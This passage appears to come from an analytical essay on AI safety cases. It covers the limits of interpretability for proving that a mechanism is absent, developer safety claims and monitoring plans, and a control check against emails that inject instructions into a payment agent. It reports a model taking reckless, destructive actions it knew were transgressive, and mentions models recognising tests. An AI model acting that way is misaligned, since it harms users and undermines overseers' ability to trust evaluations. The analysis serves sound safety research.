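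A failed search has no comparable test. A working circuit is a short proof that a circuit exists, but theorists believe there is in general no short proof that none exists. How much a failed search should lower the probability that a mechanism exists depends on how likely the search was to find it if it did. Suppose researchers start with a 10% probability that the mechanism exists. If the search would find it 70% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 3%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 9%.

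Researchers could estimate the search's success rate by training known mechanisms into copies of the model and then searching for them. But the estimate would apply only to mechanisms like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

An exhaustive search proves absence, within limits. If no unit in a sparse network has more than 10 incoming connections, the bound from the section on circuits gives the following numbers of candidates for one output unit.

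| Units in the circuit | Candidate circuits, at most | Time for one input at a thousand runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 million | 4 hours |
| 6 | 403 million | 5 days |
| 7 | 11 billion | 4 months |

If researchers test every circuit of up to five units and none works, they have shown that no circuit that small produces the given output on the given input. A circuit of 12 or 500 units could still produce it, so the search would miss the mechanism in a model that spreads the behaviour over many units. Ruling out small mechanisms supports a claim that there is no mechanism only if there is some reason to expect the mechanism to be small, and no theorem provides one.

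The researchers also need a definition of the forbidden mechanism that a program can check. For single units, they can use the fast test for concept units, which checks whether any unit is active on one list of texts and inactive on another. If no unit is, the result is conclusive for those lists, but a combination of units could still distinguish the same texts. "Concealing a mistake" is also much harder to define by a list than "written in French".

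### Ordinary inputs and rare ones

A parameter that is small on ordinary text may be large on the inputs that matter most for safety. Suppose a dictionary has 100 active features on most tokens but 5,000 on one token in 100,000. The average is then 100.05, which is too close to 100 for anyone to notice the exception. At a thousand runs a second, testing every set of five active features would take 21 hours on a typical token and more than 800,000 years on the exceptional one.

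Larger samples help only up to a point. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million prompts, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

Some parameters can't vary in this way because the architecture fixes them. K3's router selects 16 experts per layer whether the prompt is malicious or harmless, and a weight-sparse transformer has the same non-zero weights on every input. By contrast, researchers have to measure circuit size, the number of undecided units and, in most dictionaries, the number of active features. They could cap the active features by keeping only the 100 strongest, but then whatever those features miss ends up in the reconstruction error. A safety case that relies on such a cap should therefore also include a limit on the error,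 checked on unusual prompts such as the disguised malware request in the section on active features.

Gao and colleagues propose building bridges for a narrow distribution, such as deception or refusal, which would partly avoid this problem. Researchers would collect prompts on which a frontier model deceives or refuses, along with similar prompts on which it doesn't, and train the sparse model and its bridges on those prompts alone. They would then test any circuit they found as in the quotation-mark experiment. But each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it too can leave out part of the frontier model's activations.

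If this worked, it would be good evidence that the frontier model uses a particular piece of information when it deceives or refuses on such prompts. Refusal is probably easier to start with, because refusals are common and easy to recognise. The deception prompts would include only kinds of deception that researchers can already detect. The circuit might not cover other kinds, so the method is much better suited to showing that a mechanism exists than to showing that none does.

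### What developers claim now

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Two months earlier, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the alignment risk of a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". Anthropic attributes its increased uncertainty to incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore changed because of observed behaviour, not because of a discovery about the inside of a model.

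The argument behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out eight main claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This is a claim of absence, and it has four supports:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial
- the particular training processes behind the current models
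- an assessment of the models' alignment.

Each support on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose the probability of misalignment starts at 50% and each support is three times as likely to appear in an aligned model as in a misaligned one. Four independent supports would reduce that probability to about 1%, but four that share one blind spot, and so count as a single piece of evidence, would reduce it only to 25%. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Anthropic also acknowledges that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

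*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises similar concerns about an earlier model. It argues that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never reaches the text, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It also argues that because the evaluators are mostly models from the same family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are overconfident, not that the model is unsafe. Even incomplete evidence from a model's internals would be valuable here, provided it didn't fail in the same situations as the behavioural tests.

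Anthropic already uses some evidence of this kind. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This is an existence claim about behaviour the researchers had already observed. It doesn't establish whether the model has other representations that they didn't look for. "Aware" is also an interpretation, since researchers can measure only which representations are active and what effect they have.

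The alignment test that Anthropic calls its most comprehensive for Opus 5.5 is behavioural. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios, on which Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but focused on whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. The rating was still "low" for a newer model in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating but complained that such judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes", because it is unclear what result would have changed them.

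OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures, which include cleaning the training data, isolating the model, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitoring agents live with the ability to pause a run automatically. All of these concern the model's surroundings and behaviour, not its internal mechanisms.

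OpenAI suggests tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which work has to stop. A developer could similarly track a structural parameter such as a dictionary's reconstruction error, and stop relying on explanations from the dictionary once the error on important prompts passes a limit.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process. It also said OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and so depends heavily on security and isolation. In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

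Another assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The record of internal use is finite, so assessors could in principle search all of it. The claim about detectability covers attempts that haven't happened yet, and depends on whether a model has to put its reasoning into readable text. thezvi welcomes the four projects but objects that they are short pilots, with much less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

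### How much understanding is enough?

Gao and colleagues describe their ultimate goal as fully understanding a model's computations. If researchers knew what every part of a model did, they could check each part to establish that a mechanism was absent. The group hopes that sparse models will make this possible without data for any particular task, by letting researchers start from nodes they understand and follow the connections. So far, Gao and colleagues are "confident" about the quotation-mark circuit and "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, but only for the inputs in their tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that even in sparse models, most single weights lack a reliable explanation.

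In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a medical scan that would reliably detect most of a model's problems, including a tendency to deceive. Such a scan wouldn't need to explain everything about the model, but it would need a high success rate at finding problems that researchers hadn't planted.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved further away from the goal of full understanding. They favoured working on concrete safety problems, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on tasks with a clear test of success. This approach suits claims about particular outputs and mechanisms, because a method can help with such claims without covering the whole model.

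Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubted that the mechanistic approach would succeed. They argued that large models are complex systems whose behaviour may not reduce to mechanisms simple enough for people to grasp, and that years of work had yielded little of practical use. They preferred to study representations spread across many units. The hardness theorems give this view some support, but they show only that short explanations can be hard to find in the worst case, not that none exist. Gao and colleagues' results, published later that year, show that training can produce models with short explanations for simple tasks, though very inefficiently.

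Similar criticisms predate this exchange. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) discuss critics who thought the field's methods produced a false sense of understanding and would not generalise to real problems. Vilas and colleagues accept much of this, saying that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour and call it a mechanism without working out what the component does. In one case, researchers located facts in the middle layers of a language model, but later work showed that knowing a fact's location didn't tell them where to intervene to change it.

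They reply that neuroscientists have faced the same problem and learned how to deal with it. Researchers had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood what the parts did only after working out which computational steps the task requires. Vilas and colleagues therefore want explanations at several levels: what the system does and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out the steps. They also warn against hoping that a complete low-level map will be enough to explain the system, as some neuroscientists hoped a full wiring diagram would be for the brain.

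This advice is sound for claims about mechanisms, and a safety case that only locates a behaviour should get little credit for it. But describing a mechanism at more levels doesn't show that there are no other mechanisms. The disagreement over full understanding matters most for claims that something is absent. For those claims, partial methods can offer only a success rate, and nobody yet knows that rate for a frontier model.

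### A claim with its limits written in

Suppose a company lets an AI agent decide whether to pay suppliers. For each decision, the agent reads an order, a delivery note and some other documents, mostly emails. The accounting system takes the payee and the amount from the order, so the agent decides only whether to pay. The company worries that a supplier could send an email that persuades the agent to pay for goods that never arrived. Its safety case could include this claim:

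> Whenever the agent pays without human review, the order and the delivery note together are a sufficient reason for paying, no matter which of the other documents are deleted. There are at most ten other documents.

Before each payment, the company runs the agent on the order and the delivery note together with each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of the other ten documents. If the agent decides to pay in every run, the payment goes through. Otherwise a person decides. If an email had changed the decision from refusal to payment, at least one run without it would have ended in a refusal. At a hundred runs a second, the check takes about ten seconds per payment, or about an hour and a half a day for 500 payments.

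The claim depends on several assumptions, which the company can monitor.

| Assumption | Limit | How to monitor it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few other documents | 10 | Count them before each decision | A person decides |
| The agent reads nothing else | No web pages or stored memories | Compare its log with the list of documents | A person decides |
| Runs are repeatable | Same decision in 20 repeats | Repeat a sample of decisions every day | Stop automatic payments |
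| The tested model is the one that pays | Same weights and instructions | Compare version records | Stop automatic payments |
| Deleting documents rarely confuses the agent | 5% of sound payments held back | Review held payments every week | Change what replaces a deleted document |

The limit of ten is the structural parameter. With 20 other documents, the check would take almost three hours per payment. The company could keep the number down by treating a whole email thread as one document, but the check would no longer test the effect of deleting single emails. With a larger model, each run would take more compute, but the number of runs would stay the same. The company could also replace the model without redoing a proof, because the check starts afresh with every payment.

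Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument. It doesn't show that the agent is trustworthy, and it would not catch a forged delivery note. It also doesn't show that the agent lacks a mechanism for obeying instructions in emails. To claim that, the company would have to assume a limit on the size of any such mechanism. The company can count the documents before every decision, but it can't monitor this limit, because it can measure only the circuits it has found.
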